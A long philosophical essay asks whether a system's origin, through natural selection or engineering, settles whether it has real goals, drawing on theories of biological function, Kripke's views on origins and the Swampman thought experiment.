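# Does how a system came to exist determine what it is now? Evolved goals, engineered goals and the test cases

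## What does it mean to say that a thing's origin settles what it is now?

Animals seem to want things. A fox hunts, a moth looks for a mate, and even a bacterium swims towards food. Some machines behave in a similar way. A chess program plays to win, and a software agent keeps trying until it finishes its task. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree over whether "goal" means the same thing in the two cases. Those who think the meanings differ often point out that natural selection shaped animals over many generations, whereas engineers built the machines. This is an origin argument, which infers what a thing is like now from how it came to exist.

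1. A system has real goals only if selection produced them.
2. Engineers put an engineered system's goals there.
3. So an engineered system has no real goals.

A real goal belongs to the system itself and sets a standard its behaviour can meet or miss. A river runs to the sea, but it has no such standard, because a river that meets a dam hasn't failed at anything. A shopping list does set a standard (the shopper may come home without eggs), but the standard belongs to the shopper, not the list. Biologists apply a similar idea to parts of the body. A man's pineal gland can have the function of secreting melatonin even while it is unable to secrete any, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, and so a doctor can call the gland faulty.

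The philosopher Maarten Boudry defends a version of the argument in *What Does AI Want?*. Boudry thinks the word "goal" covers two different concepts. Evolved creatures have bundles of drives that hold steady across contexts and come with a sense of self and an impulse towards self-preservation, whereas digital systems have narrow, programmed targets and want nothing beyond those. The distinction doesn't depend on consciousness, since a moth with deceptive wing markings has no idea what it is doing. But how many copies the moth's genes leave depends on whether the trick works, while a deployed language model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. Boudry's notion of a goal includes more than premise 1 needs. A worker bee that dies from stinging an intruder has presumably pursued a goal, though not self-preservation.

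### Where the argument is open to attack

Premise 1 requires a certain kind of history, but a critic can reply that some present feature of the system would do instead. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, compared two types of small neural network that evolved in the same simple simulated environment, each controlling an artificial organism. In one type the connections ran only forwards, while in the other the elements constrained one another. Both types were equally fit, but on Albantakis's analysis only the second formed a causally autonomous entity, so it makes sense to ask what matters to the system itself only for that type. This doesn't refute premise 1, under which selection is necessary but need not be sufficient. But it suggests that the requirement may really be the right wiring, which selection is only one way to produce.

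The biologist Johannes Jaeger firmly defends premise 2. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), Jaeger argues that an algorithm's goals are "ultimately always imposed from outside", because humans supply the instructions, objectives, labelled data and computing environment. Jaeger extends this to large language models, whose objectives are coded indirectly. A critic can accept that humans impose the objective and still doubt that the finished system's goals match it. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) also treats artefacts as having ends that come from outside, but adds that nothing inside an artefact confines it to its intended functions, and that complex artefacts can behave in ways no designer fully foresees. A critic can also reply more directly that a system may have a goal even if someone else put it there.

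The conclusion follows from the two premises only with an unstated assumption, that nothing can be both selected and engineered. If a system could be both, its goals could pass the test in premise 1 even though premise 2 was also true of it. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) relies on this division when it sorts every path to superintelligence under design or evolution, but it concedes that programs which evolve inside a computer present "a less clear situation". Dogs are an older example. As Boudry points out, breeders spent thousands of years choosing which animals would reproduce without knowing the underlying genetics. A sheepdog's urge to herd came from selection by people.

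### Constitutive, causal and evidential readings

The claim that a system's origin determines whether it has goals is ambiguous, because "determines" can mean more than one thing. Much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

On a constitutive reading, having a certain origin is part of having the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* gives the example of a mosquito bite. A surgeon could make a mark on the skin that no examination could distinguish from a mosquito bite, but it wouldn't be one, because no mosquito was involved.

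On a weaker, causal reading, the past produced some feature the thing now has. Radiation can give a person cancer, but the cancer is a state of the body, and the same tumour with a different cause would still be cancer.

On an evidential reading, a thing's origin is only a clue to what it is now. A mushroom from a supermarket is very probably safe to eat, and one that a stranger picked in a wood is less certain to be. But coming from a supermarket doesn't make a mushroom safe, and a chemist who had tested it for poisons could ignore where it came from.

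Boudry's writings contain all three. He says genes have interests "in virtue of" a feedback loop of replication across generations, which sounds constitutive. His Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) makes the causal claim that Darwinian selection is a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works as well in a computer as in carbon. Both sides of a neighbouring debate accept that claim. Dan Hendrycks had argued that AI systems will undergo natural selection and acquire instinctive drives as a result, and *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich 2024) disputes whether the process will take place, not what it would produce. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry 2025) says the "crucial detail" about a superhuman computer is whether it evolved, and uses that history as evidence of how dangerous the machine is likely to be.

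Only the constitutive reading supports the argument's conclusion. If selection merely causes goals, something else might cause them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Essential vs. Accidental Properties* gives the example of a house fire. Perhaps the house would never have burned down if Ed hadn't lit a cigarette, but it doesn't follow that it could not have burned down in some other way. Similarly, it may both be true that foxes would have no goals if their ancestors had not gone through selection and that a thing with no ancestors could have goals. The evidential reading supports even less, only a presumption that a closer look might overturn. Treating this presumption as conclusive is what logicians call the genetic fallacy.

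### Sunburns, banknotes and hardness

A historical property is one that a thing has only because of its past, and the stock example is sunburn. *Sunburn* (1993) classes it among "causally committed" properties, those that require a cause of a certain kind. If a sunlamp reddened someone's skin in exactly the same way, the same ointment would help, but it would be wrong to call the injury sunburn. Since sunburn is by definition caused by the sun, experiments could show only that the sun damages skin.

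A genuine banknote is another example, because being issued by the right authority makes it genuine. *Copies, Replicas, and Counterfeits of Artworks and Artefacts* proposes that a counterfeit is something a person makes to convince others that it has a historical property it lacks. But it can be hard to say which part of the history counts. In 1925 the swindler Alves dos Reis used false orders to get the London banknote printers Waterlow and Sons to produce 500-escudo notes of the Bank of Portugal. The printer was respectable and the serial numbers matched those of notes already in circulation, but the bank had never authorised the order. Some writers treat the episode as a form of counterfeiting, while at least one insists that the notes were genuine currency, illegally produced.

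To find out whether a stone is hard, one scratches it. How the stone formed may explain why it is hard, but whether it is hard depends on what it is like now, whatever its past. This makes hardness a present-state property. Philosophers have a related but stricter notion, the intrinsic property. As Vallentyne puts the intuitive idea in *Intrinsic Properties Defined*, whether a thing has an intrinsic property at a time depends only on what the thing is like at that time, and not on any wholly distinct object or time.

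### The exact-duplicate test

Some properties depend only on a thing's present physical state, while others also depend on its past. To tell which sort a property is, we can imagine an exact duplicate of something that has it, physically identical at that moment but with a different past, and ask whether the duplicate has the property too. A duplicate of a hard stone is also hard. A duplicate of a sunburnt arm, assembled a second ago in a laboratory, is red and sore but not sunburnt, because the sun didn't cause its condition.

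The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out his remarks on duplicates. Lewis observed that a perfect duplicate of a thing shares all its intrinsic properties, but that duplicates in different surroundings will differ in their extrinsic properties. Some of those extrinsic properties depend on a thing's present surroundings rather than its history. A stone's weight changes if someone carries it to the moon, and a chair's distance from a bush changes if someone moves the bush. A test for historical properties therefore has to put the duplicate in the same kind of place as the original and vary only the past.

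The test also relies on a judgement about what to call the duplicate, and that judgement may have no firm basis. Ruth Millikan, one of the main defenders of historical theories of the mind, raises this worry in *On Swampkinds* (2014). Some words cover two features that nearly always occur together. To "go around" something usually means both tracing a circle about it and passing its front, side and back in turn. If the thing keeps turning to face the walker, the walker only traces the circle, and past usage doesn't clearly settle whether that counts as going around it. A duplicate with no past could be a similar case, since it has everything except the usual history, and the verdict would then be partly a decision about words. The worry is reasonable for the most famous duplicate, Donald Davidson's Swampman, whom lightning creates by accident.

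### Gold and tigers

The same test sorts kinds of thing. Gold is defined by its make-up, as the element with atomic number 79. In his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined learning that gold had always been blue and only looked yellow because of an optical illusion. He thought newspapers would report that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. Iron pyrites, or fool's gold, looks like gold but has a different inner structure, so it isn't gold. An exact duplicate of a gold ring is gold, wherever its atoms came from. The same question arises for lab-grown diamonds.

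Species are the usual example of kinds defined by descent. Many biologists treat a species as a branch of the family tree, so that an animal is a tiger because its ancestors were tigers. On that view, an exact duplicate of a tiger made in a laboratory would not be a tiger, even if it could breed with tigers. Kripke, at least in his examples, appeals to internal structure instead. An animal that looked just like a tiger but turned out to be a reptile would not be a tiger, because it would have the wrong internal structure. Zoologists seldom have to choose between these views, since tigers inherit their internal structure from other tigers. Defenders of historical theories of function also group organs by descent, tracing inheritance from ancestral parts to present ones, which lets them ask what an emu's useless wing was once for.

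### Kripke on where a thing came from

Kripke also made a well-known claim about origins that is easy to confuse with premise 1. He thought that Queen Elizabeth II could not have been the daughter of Mr and Mrs Truman. The Trumans might have had a daughter who resembled her in many ways and even became Queen of England, but that daughter would have been a different woman. Likewise, a carpenter might have made a table exactly like the one in Kripke's lecture room from another block of wood, but it would have been a different table.

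Kripke suggested that there might be something like a proof that a table could not have been made from a different block. Let B be the table, A the block it came from, and C a different block. In one possible situation, the carpenter makes B from A and a second table, D, from C. B and D are then distinct, and Kripke held that distinct things could not have been identical. So if the carpenter had made D from C and left A alone, D would still not have been B. The argument assumes that making one table does not interfere with making the other. It also assumes that any table made from C in the second situation is D, which a critic may not want to grant.

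Whether or not the proof succeeds, it is about *which* thing something is. Kripke's example depends on the fact that his two tables may be alike in every external detail. Premise 1 is about what a thing is like, and the claim that this very machine could not have come from another factory implies nothing about that. Historical properties also don't have to be essential in Kripke's sense. Someone who spent Christmas 2007 in Tennessee can never lose that property, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* notes, but could have spent the day somewhere else.

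### Is having a goal like being sunburnt or like being hard?

The dispute over premise 1 is about what the duplicate test shows about goals. The clearest statement of the sunburn view comes from teleosemantics, the family of theories on which what a mental state represents depends on functions. Most of its defenders trace functions to past selection. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023) summarises this standard position as the view that a state represents something "by virtue of having a particular history". On this view, if wanting food involves representing food, a duplicate with no history does not want food, even if it eats eagerly.

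Boudry's position is harder to classify. Steady drives and a coherent sense of self seem to be properties of a system's present state, and a duplicate fox would have them. Even the feedback loop of replication lies partly in the future, and a duplicate moth could lay eggs as well as the original could.

Jaeger thinks that having goals, like being hard, depends on what a thing is now, but still denies that machines have goals. For Jaeger, an organism is an agent because it continually manufactures itself: a cell makes its own proteins and fats, maintains the conditions in which they fold and assemble, and regulates what crosses its membrane. Evolution often produces the behaviour that keeps this going, but the organism has goals of its own because it manufactures itself. A duplicate bacterium would do so from its first second, so it would have goals too. Computer programs don't manufacture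 themselves, so on this view they lack goals because of what they are now. Rejecting premise 1 therefore doesn't show that a machine has goals, and we still have to examine the machine to find out.

In a 2009 survey of analytic philosophers, 51.1% accepted or leaned towards externalism, the view that what a person believes or desires depends partly on things outside the person, while 20% endorsed the opposite view. The past is only one of the outside things that might matter, so presumably fewer than half would say that having a goal depends on the past, as having a sunburn does.

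## Why might only a history of selection give a thing real goals?

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Both effects are useful, since doctors listen to the noise through a stethoscope, but only pumping is the heart's function. A theory of functions has to explain this difference, and also why a heart that can't pump is still supposed to, even though nothing it does now makes pumping its function rather than lying still.

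This matters for premise 1 because a real goal also sets a standard that a thing can fail to meet. If only past selection could make it true that a heart nobody designed is supposed to pump, then perhaps only selection could make a fox's hunt a failure when the rabbit gets away.

### Why present behaviour doesn't seem to be enough

The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is whatever it contributes to some ability of a larger system, regardless of the part's history. On this view, the heart's function is to pump because its pumping helps to explain how the body circulates blood. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) objects that clouds would then have the function of making rain, since rain helps to explain how the water cycle keeps soil moist. But clouds have no purpose, and a cloud that passes without raining hasn't malfunctioned. Cummins also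 held that whatever functions as a pump must be capable of pumping, so a diseased heart would lose its function as soon as it began to fail.

Resemblance to working hearts is not enough to make a defective heart a heart. A piece of driftwood can look just like an oar without being one, and Millikan doubts that anyone could list the features a broken can opener must share with working ones. What a thing typically does is no better a guide to its purpose. Perhaps most mating displays fail to attract a mate, but attracting one is still their purpose.

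Another suggestion is that a thing's function is what it would do in normal conditions. A mouse runs from a cat, though not when it is under water or has just swallowed cyanide. But being under water is normal for a shark, so we need to know what makes conditions normal for mice. They can't be the conditions in which a mouse works properly, because "properly" is the word that needs explaining. Millikan points out that they can't be the conditions most mice are in either. If every mouse but one were thrown into outer space, outer space would become normal for the remaining mouse too, and its main disposition in normal conditions would be to explode. Millikan concludes that normal conditions must be something like those in which the behaviour of past mice helped them to survive, which is already an appeal to history.

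The argument raises problems for the alternatives, but it doesn't prove that only a history of selection can give a thing real goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who still define malfunction as a statistical abnormality, and others who think biology doesn't need the notion.

### How Wright, Millikan and Neander use history

In his 1973 paper *Functions*, the philosopher Larry Wright started from the idea that to say what something is for is to explain why it is there. On Wright's definition, the function of X is Z when both of these conditions hold:

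- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts are there because they pump, not because they thump, although thumping is also a consequence of having a heart. The condition about consequences rules out cases such as oxygen in the blood. Oxygen is there because it binds to haemoglobin, but binding isn't its function, because binding is how it gets there and not a result of its being there. The definition also works for artefacts. *Function and Teleology* gives the example of windscreen wipers, which are on a car because they clear water from the glass.

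Christopher Boorse replied with a counterexample in 1976. A scientist builds a laser and connects it by a rubber hose to a supply of chlorine. The hose springs a leak, and the gas knocks the scientist out. Releasing gas is a consequence of the leak, and the leak is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would have mended it. Both of Wright's conditions hold, but nobody would say that the leak is *for* releasing gas.

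Millikan has a different complaint about Wright's use of "because". Wright denied that "X is there because it does Z" means that things like X did Z in the past. Millikan can't see how a fact about what hearts do now could have caused them to be here.

Her own definition, from *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), puts the causes in the past. The full version takes up two chapters, but Millikan later gave a rough summary. An item A has F as what she calls a "proper function" if one of these conditions holds:

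- A is a copy of earlier items that actually did F, partly because of the features that A inherited from them, and A exists because they did F.
- A is the product of an earlier device that had F as its own function, and that normally gets F done by producing things like A.

The leak in Boorse's hose meets neither condition. It isn't a copy of earlier leaks that spread by releasing gas, and no device made it in order to release gas. The copying condition is too loose, though, because it also fits each stage of any repeating cycle. Millikan (2021) explains in *Biofunctions* that the full definition therefore requires competition. Items with the feature must have done better than actual rivals without it because of what the feature did.

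On this definition, a deaf ear is still for hearing because it descends from ears that heard. Millikan says that "proper" comes from the Latin *proprius*, "one's own", and isn't meant as praise. Such a function belongs to the ear itself, whatever anyone wants from it, which is close to what premise 1 needs. But it sets only a weak standard, because saying that the ear ought to hear just compares it with its ancestors and doesn't imply that hearing is good. Millikan also accepts that an accidental exact duplicate of a person would have no functions at all, which many philosophers find hard to believe.

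*Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) defends a narrower definition for the parts of organisms. On this definition, a part's function is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that both contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in passing on genes, including through relatives they helped) and caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. This is the standard version of what philosophers call a selected-effects function. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping because it is the same type of part as the hearts that selection favoured for pumping.

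Natural selection once favoured the forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors because they were good for flying, but a penguin's flipper isn't a faulty wing. Some philosophers therefore count only recent selection. In a 1998 survey, Buller pointed out that writers had conflated two theories. On one, selection must have favoured a trait over alternatives. On the other, it is enough that the trait's effects helped ancestors to survive and reproduce, even if no ancestor ever lacked it. If the weaker theory is right, premise 1 is too strong, since a trait's history of helping ancestors would be enough without any selection.

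### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps at small, dark things that move past it, and in a pond most of these are insects. Philosophers have used this case for decades to test theories of this kind.

Suppose ancestral frogs differed in how their eyes and tongues worked together. In some, a small, dark, moving shape triggered a visual signal that made the tongue shoot out. These frogs ate better and left more offspring, so the wiring spread, and frogs alive today have inherited it. The tongue mechanism's function is to feed the frog, because that is what it did for those ancestors.

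To get from there to a standard of error, Millikan asks what had to be true for the signal to have been useful when the mechanism fed the frog's ancestors. There had to be food in front of them. (Oxygen and gravity were also necessary, but they were present whether or not the signal fired.) So the signal means something like "frog food here now". If an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past a frog and the frog snaps at it, the signal was false. This doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the frog, and the signal would still be false if the frog had spent its life in a laboratory where pellets outnumbered flies.

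Neander derives a different standard of error from the same history. A frog's eye responds to size, darkness and movement. It has never responded to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had. On this view, the signal means that something small, dark and moving is present, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. But Neander does count it as an error when a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain involved in vision, snaps at an experimenter's hand or even at its own limbs.

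### How specific is a function?

The same difficulty comes up wherever selection favours a chain of effects. Neander imagined a population of antelopes in which a new form of haemoglobin spread. It took up more oxygen, so the antelopes could live on higher ground, where the summer pasture was richer, and as a result they were healthier and had more young. Selection favoured the haemoglobin because of the whole chain, and it isn't obvious which of the effects is its function.

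Some philosophers think it does no harm to choose different effects of a part as its function. A cardiologist may say that the heart's function is to pump, and a lung specialist that it is to bring nutrients to cells, and both can be right. Fagerberg and Garson disagree in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*. On their view, only the nearest effect is the function, so the heart is for pumping and the circulatory system is for circulating blood. If keeping the animal alive were a function of the heart, it would also be a function of the liver and the lungs, and the parts of the body would no longer have different jobs. In 1995, Neander had taken the middle position that a part can have many functions but malfunctions only when it can't perform the most specific one. For example, biologists don't say that the ovaries are malfunctioning when blocked fallopian tubes make conception impossible.

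Fagerberg and Garson's rule works well for organs, since a surgeon can use it to identify which part to repair, but it works less well for goals. If the only standard for a hunting fox were moving its legs correctly, losing the rabbit wouldn't count as failure.

Choosing the far end of the chain causes the opposite problem. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Freestone treats self-perpetuation as the final goal of every living thing, and feeding, moving and courting as derived from it (though Freestone also thinks all goals are partly illusory). But if a fox looking for food and a fox looking for shelter both have the goal of perpetuating themselves, the theory no longer distinguishes between them. A defender of premise 1 needs a principled way to choose a point in the middle, and the history of selection alone doesn't seem to provide one.

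### Harvey's heart

William Harvey worked out what the heart does more than two centuries before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. When Harvey said that the heart was for circulating blood, he can't have meant that natural selection favoured hearts because they circulated it. Wright, Boorse and Ernest Nagel all objected on these grounds to defining functions by natural selection. Wright added that such a definition would make it contradictory to say that a divine creator gave organs their functions, and a definition surely shouldn't rule that out.

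Millikan replies that she isn't trying to describe what people have in mind when they use the word "function". Harvey could recognise a function without knowing what made it one, just as goldsmiths could recognise gold long before anyone had heard of atomic numbers. Neander thinks this reply concedes too much, because describing concepts is a proper part of the philosophy of science. But she thinks the concept that matters is that of modern biologists, who know about natural selection, and that Harvey may have had a different one.

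Either reply probably saves the theory of biological functions, but it is less clear that either helps premise 1. We can't work out whether a machine can have a goal from what biologists mean when they talk about kidneys. Millikan herself also points out a risk in her comparison with gold, since jade turned out to be two minerals that people had taken for one. She claims that functions are not like jade, and that a history of the right kind lies behind all the actual cases. This is an empirical claim and could be false. If goals turned out to be like jade, some might depend on selection and others on something else.

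### Which processes count as selection?

Neander's definition mentions only natural selection, which works by reproduction. The philosopher Justin Garson thinks this is too narrow. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016), he defines a trait's function as the activity that helped its bearer either reproduce more or last longer than others in a population. His main example is the connections between nerve cells. As a brain develops, some connections survive and others wither, partly depending on what they do. Connections don't reproduce, but on Garson's account a surviving connection can have the function of doing whatever kept it in place, so new functions can appear within one animal's lifetime.

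Critics reply that the broader theory assigns functions to too many things. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they resist the waves, but resisting waves isn't what their hardness is for. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, answers such objections by spelling out what a population is. Its members have to affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing, and rocks that merely lie on the same beach mostly don't. But competing organisms of different species do, and *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* examines whether they would gain functions simply by outlasting their competitors. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, argue that the theory's breadth removes some of the usual obstacles to applying selected effects in ecology.

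Each widening of "selection" makes premise 1 easier to believe and also easier to satisfy. The premise would exclude almost every machine if only Darwinian evolution counted as selection, but far fewer if a thing only had to outlast its rivals because of what it did.

### From functions to goals

A heart has a function, but it doesn't pursue anything. Okasha (2022) observes in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Antlers don't do anything that could be aimed at an end. Activities can have goals, and so can the animals that carry them out. We can say either that the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer place or that this is the swallow's goal. So even if history explains every function, a goal requires something more.

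Ernest Nagel suggested that a process is directed at a goal if it can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes, and if it adjusts to stay on course when something disturbs it. A standard example is how the human body keeps its blood at about 90% water. Nagel had to add another condition to exclude a marble in a bowl, which also ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. Requiring a history of selection would exclude the marble too, since the fact that earlier marbles rolled downhill doesn't explain why marbles exist now.

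This suggests combining the two ideas: perhaps a system has a goal when it brings about some result flexibly, and selection favoured it or its ancestors for bringing about that result. Nicholas Shea's theory of representation has roughly this form. Shea looks for outcomes that a system produces in response to a range of inputs and that have been stabilised by natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but one that also responds to light just about does. Shea also lets design replace this history, but premise 1 does not.

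David Papineau applies the theory to desires. On his account, a desire is for whatever effect led some past process of selection to favour it. Hunger is for food because selection favoured hunger for getting food. But people also want things that none of their ancestors wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Papineau could reply that selection gives content to a stock of basic desires and beliefs, and that people build new desires out of the concepts in them. This seems plausible, though nobody has yet worked it out in enough detail to be fully convincing. If it succeeds, a particular goal doesn't need its own history of selection, provided its concepts come from basic desires and beliefs that have one.

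It is also unclear whether selection picks out the right goal. Many freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day as the light changes. Wright thought their goal was to keep the light constant, while the function of the movement was to maintain their oxygen supply. Okasha points out that the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but agrees that an animal's goal can differ from the benefit that made selection favour its behaviour.

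Paul Pietroski invented a more awkward case. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them detect red, which they enjoy. Every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state that sends the kimu uphill represents a place without snorf, not anything red. But if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach it. The kimu may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one at close range.

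Millikan accepts the result. Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. That may be true, but it looks like a reason for the kimu's genes rather than for the kimu. How the kimu would respond to the flag is good evidence of what they are after, and that response depends on how they are now. Neander's version is more plausible because it allows that the kimu see red, but it does so by giving weight to what their eyes can respond to. Even if an animal can have goals only because of selection, we may have to study its present behaviour to find out what they are.

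### Artefacts and learning

The theory of selected effects applies to both natural and engineered things. Wright's definition covers windscreen wipers as well as hearts. Millikan's covers tools through the condition about products, because a can opener gets its function from its maker's intentions, even if it is the first of its kind and has never opened a can. *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2020) describes how the French philosopher argued early in the twentieth century that functions are selected effects, and that "selection" includes intelligent design as well as evolution.

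Several versions of this view also count learning as a form of selection. Papineau allows for selection by reward during a person's life, Fred Dretske gives conditioning the same role, and Patrick Butlin has applied Dretske's approach to machine learning. Neander defines function in terms of natural selection alone, but her definition is for physiology, and it would be odd to conclude from it that nothing outside physiology has a function.

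Someone who wants the theory to exclude machines therefore has to explain why natural selection is special. The best reason is probably that natural selection has no purposes. A wiper's function depends on what the manufacturer wanted, whereas nobody wanted anything from the first hearts. A theory that uses functions to explain how purposes arise at all would be circular if those functions depended on someone's purposes. That is a good reason to think that the first goals came from a process without goals, but it doesn't show that every later goal must come from such a process too.

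## Could a thing with no history have goals?

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the philosopher Donald Davidson imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, leaves the swamp and moves into Davidson's house. It seems to recognise his friends, greet them in English and write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell it from Davidson.

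Davidson thinks there is still a difference. Swampman can't recognise anyone, because he has never met anyone before. He makes the sound "house", but he didn't learn it in a setting that would give it a meaning. Davidson doesn't see how Swampman can mean anything by his sounds or "have any thoughts". If Davidson is right, Swampman presumably doesn't want to go home either, since he can't think of home.

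The Swampman story illustrates Davidson's own view. Hilary Putnam had argued that what people mean by a word depends partly on things outside them. He imagined a Twin Earth, where a different substance looks and tastes just like water. When people there say "water" they mean that substance, even if they are physically just like people here. Davidson agreed, and wanted to show that we can still know our own minds. The history that mattered to him was a person's own dealings with the world, not natural selection. In a footnote, he adds that an object created by accident or by artifice could think, and that Swampman only needs time to acquire the right causal history. On Davidson's view, then, Swampman will eventually have thoughts even though he will never have ancestors. That view doesn't support premise 1 of the origin argument, that a system has real goals only if selection produced them.

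Millikan had described a similar duplicate in 1984 but explained it differently. She argued that if molecules happened to come together as your exact double, it would have no beliefs, hopes or fears, because it would lack the right evolutionary history. It would still have none however long it lived in Davidson's house, so this version does support premise 1.

### From the story to an objection

Many readers found these verdicts so hard to believe that they turned the example against the theories behind them. Boorse had already tried something similar in 1976 with a population of rabbits that came together by accident. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Boorse thought the parts of these rabbits would have functions even though the rabbits had no ancestors. Jerry Fodor did the same with Swampman in 1994. In a passage that *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* quotes,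 Fodor says the unbiased view is that Swampman thinks much of what Davidson thinks, for example that it's Wednesday and that water is wet. Applied to goals, the objection runs:

- If having a goal depends on having the right history, Swampman has no goals when he first appears.
- But Swampman does have goals when he first appears. He wants, for example, to get out of the cold water.
- So having a goal doesn't depend on having the right history.

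The argument is valid, and its first step only states what a historical theory implies, so the dispute is about the second step. Everyone can agree that Swampman doesn't remember Davidson's wedding and that the wife he seems to miss isn't his, so a modest goal makes a better example, such as getting out of cold water, which doesn't depend on knowing anyone.

Consciousness provides the best support for the second step. Many philosophers find it plausible that what people feel at a given moment depends only on their physical state at that moment. If so, Swampman's feet feel as cold to him as Davidson's would have felt to Davidson. The encyclopedia argues that if Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that he sees something red, and such a state is already about something. Likewise, it is hard to see how cold feet could bother Swampman without his wanting, in some sense,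 to warm them. Fred Dretske avoided this conclusion by denying that Swampman feels anything. Michael Tye at first disagreed but later came to the same view. Their position is consistent, but it requires giving up a second widely held opinion to reject the first.

### Accepting that Swampman has no goals

Millikan accepts the verdict and, in *On Swampkinds*, takes it further than most people would. Words such as "tall", "strong" and "quick" compare a creature with others of its biological group. Swampman has no such group, so he is neither tall nor short. His organs work neither well nor badly, except relative to someone's interests. If his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, then making soup is as much its function as thinking. Millikan concludes that if nothing determines whether Swampman uses his brain correctly, he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and so doesn't think at all.

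Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, illustrates this reasoning with a heart attack. A clot blocks one of Lalor's coronary arteries, and at that moment an exact duplicate appears, also clutching its chest. On the historical view, something is wrong with Lalor but not with the duplicate, because nothing in the duplicate's past gives its heart the function of pumping. Dretske gave a similar example, in which a storm in a junkyard throws together a copy of his old car, but the needle on the fuel gauge doesn't respond to the fuel in the tank. Dretske thinks we would be wrong to call the gauge broken, though we would be tempted to, because nobody designed it to do anything.

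The verdict about the car is fairly easy to accept, but the verdict about the duplicate isn't. A stuck needle does little to the car, whereas the duplicate may soon die unless its heart recovers, whether or not anyone is watching or cares. So Swampman's need for a working brain doesn't seem comparable to a cannibal's interest in soup. Millikan could reply that dying is only something that happens to the duplicate, and that a need is not yet a standard. Even if that is so, she would have to show that only history can turn a need into a standard.

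Millikan has a better argument against Fodor's alternative. Fodor held that Swampman means water by "water" because water is what would cause him to say it in circumstances close to his actual ones. But it isn't clear which circumstances should count. Swampman might also say "rabbit" when he saw a mechanical rabbit at Disneyland, and he might walk past Davidson's wife if she wore a good enough disguise. Fodor would like to set such cases aside as abnormal, but Swampman has no history to determine what is normal for him.

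This does show how hard it is to say exactly what Swampman's thoughts are about, but it is a weaker objection to the idea that he has simple goals. If he tries one muddy bank after another until he finds a way up, there is little doubt about what he is trying to do. History doesn't always settle what a thought or signal is about either. Millikan and Neander appeal to the same evolutionary past and still disagree about what a frog's visual signal means.

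*Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* takes an intermediate position, distinguishing between having no past and having a past with the wrong things. A visitor from Twin Earth who calls our water "water" is making a mistake, because years of using the word for something else outweigh what the visitor is now inclined to say. Swampman has no earlier usage to outweigh his present inclinations, so they can settle what he means.

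Lalor thinks Swampman does need a history, but only a very short one. Suppose Lalor is about to wave away a fly when his duplicate appears, so the duplicate's hand starts to move too. If there is no fly near the duplicate, the hand soon stops. If there is one, the duplicate's eyes follow it and the hand keeps moving. By then, Lalor argues, the states that control the hand are about the fly. Some causal process must tie the creature to its surroundings, and natural selection is just a slow way of doing this. This may save the historical theory, but it doesn't save premise 1, because a robot has more than a few seconds of contact with its surroundings before it leaves the factory.

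### Do imaginary cases count?

Chemists discovered that water is H₂O by studying water, and imagining a similar liquid with a different make-up cannot refute them. Millikan, Neander and Papineau say the same is true of their theories of the mind, and Millikan makes a similar comparison between functions and gold. If every real case of representation depends on selection, then a Swampman who seems to represent things is like a liquid that only seems to be water.

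Millikan wonders whether Swampman is even possible. Biologists have told her that large molecules such as haemoglobin won't form if someone just throws the ingredients together. Physics seems to allow a decomposing body to run in reverse and reassemble itself, but the resulting Swampman would run backwards too, growing younger while hamburgers came out of him and got fresher.

Millikan's main argument is about kinds. Neander had pointed out that biologists define species by descent, so Swampman isn't human. Millikan agrees, but thinks a philosopher should explain why this isn't just a fact about how biologists use a word. She answers that science studies real kinds, whose members are alike for a reason, so we can learn about all of them by examining a few. A student who dissects one frog learns about frogs in general, because frogs inherit copies of the same genes and similar pressures keep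 them alike. You and Davidson belong to such a kind. Davidson and Swampman belong to another, because they have exactly the same make-up. But Millikan thinks no kind narrower than "physical object" includes both you and Swampman. We can infer that Swampman salivates, since people generally do and he is just like one of them, but nothing in the world connects his reflexes with those of people in general.

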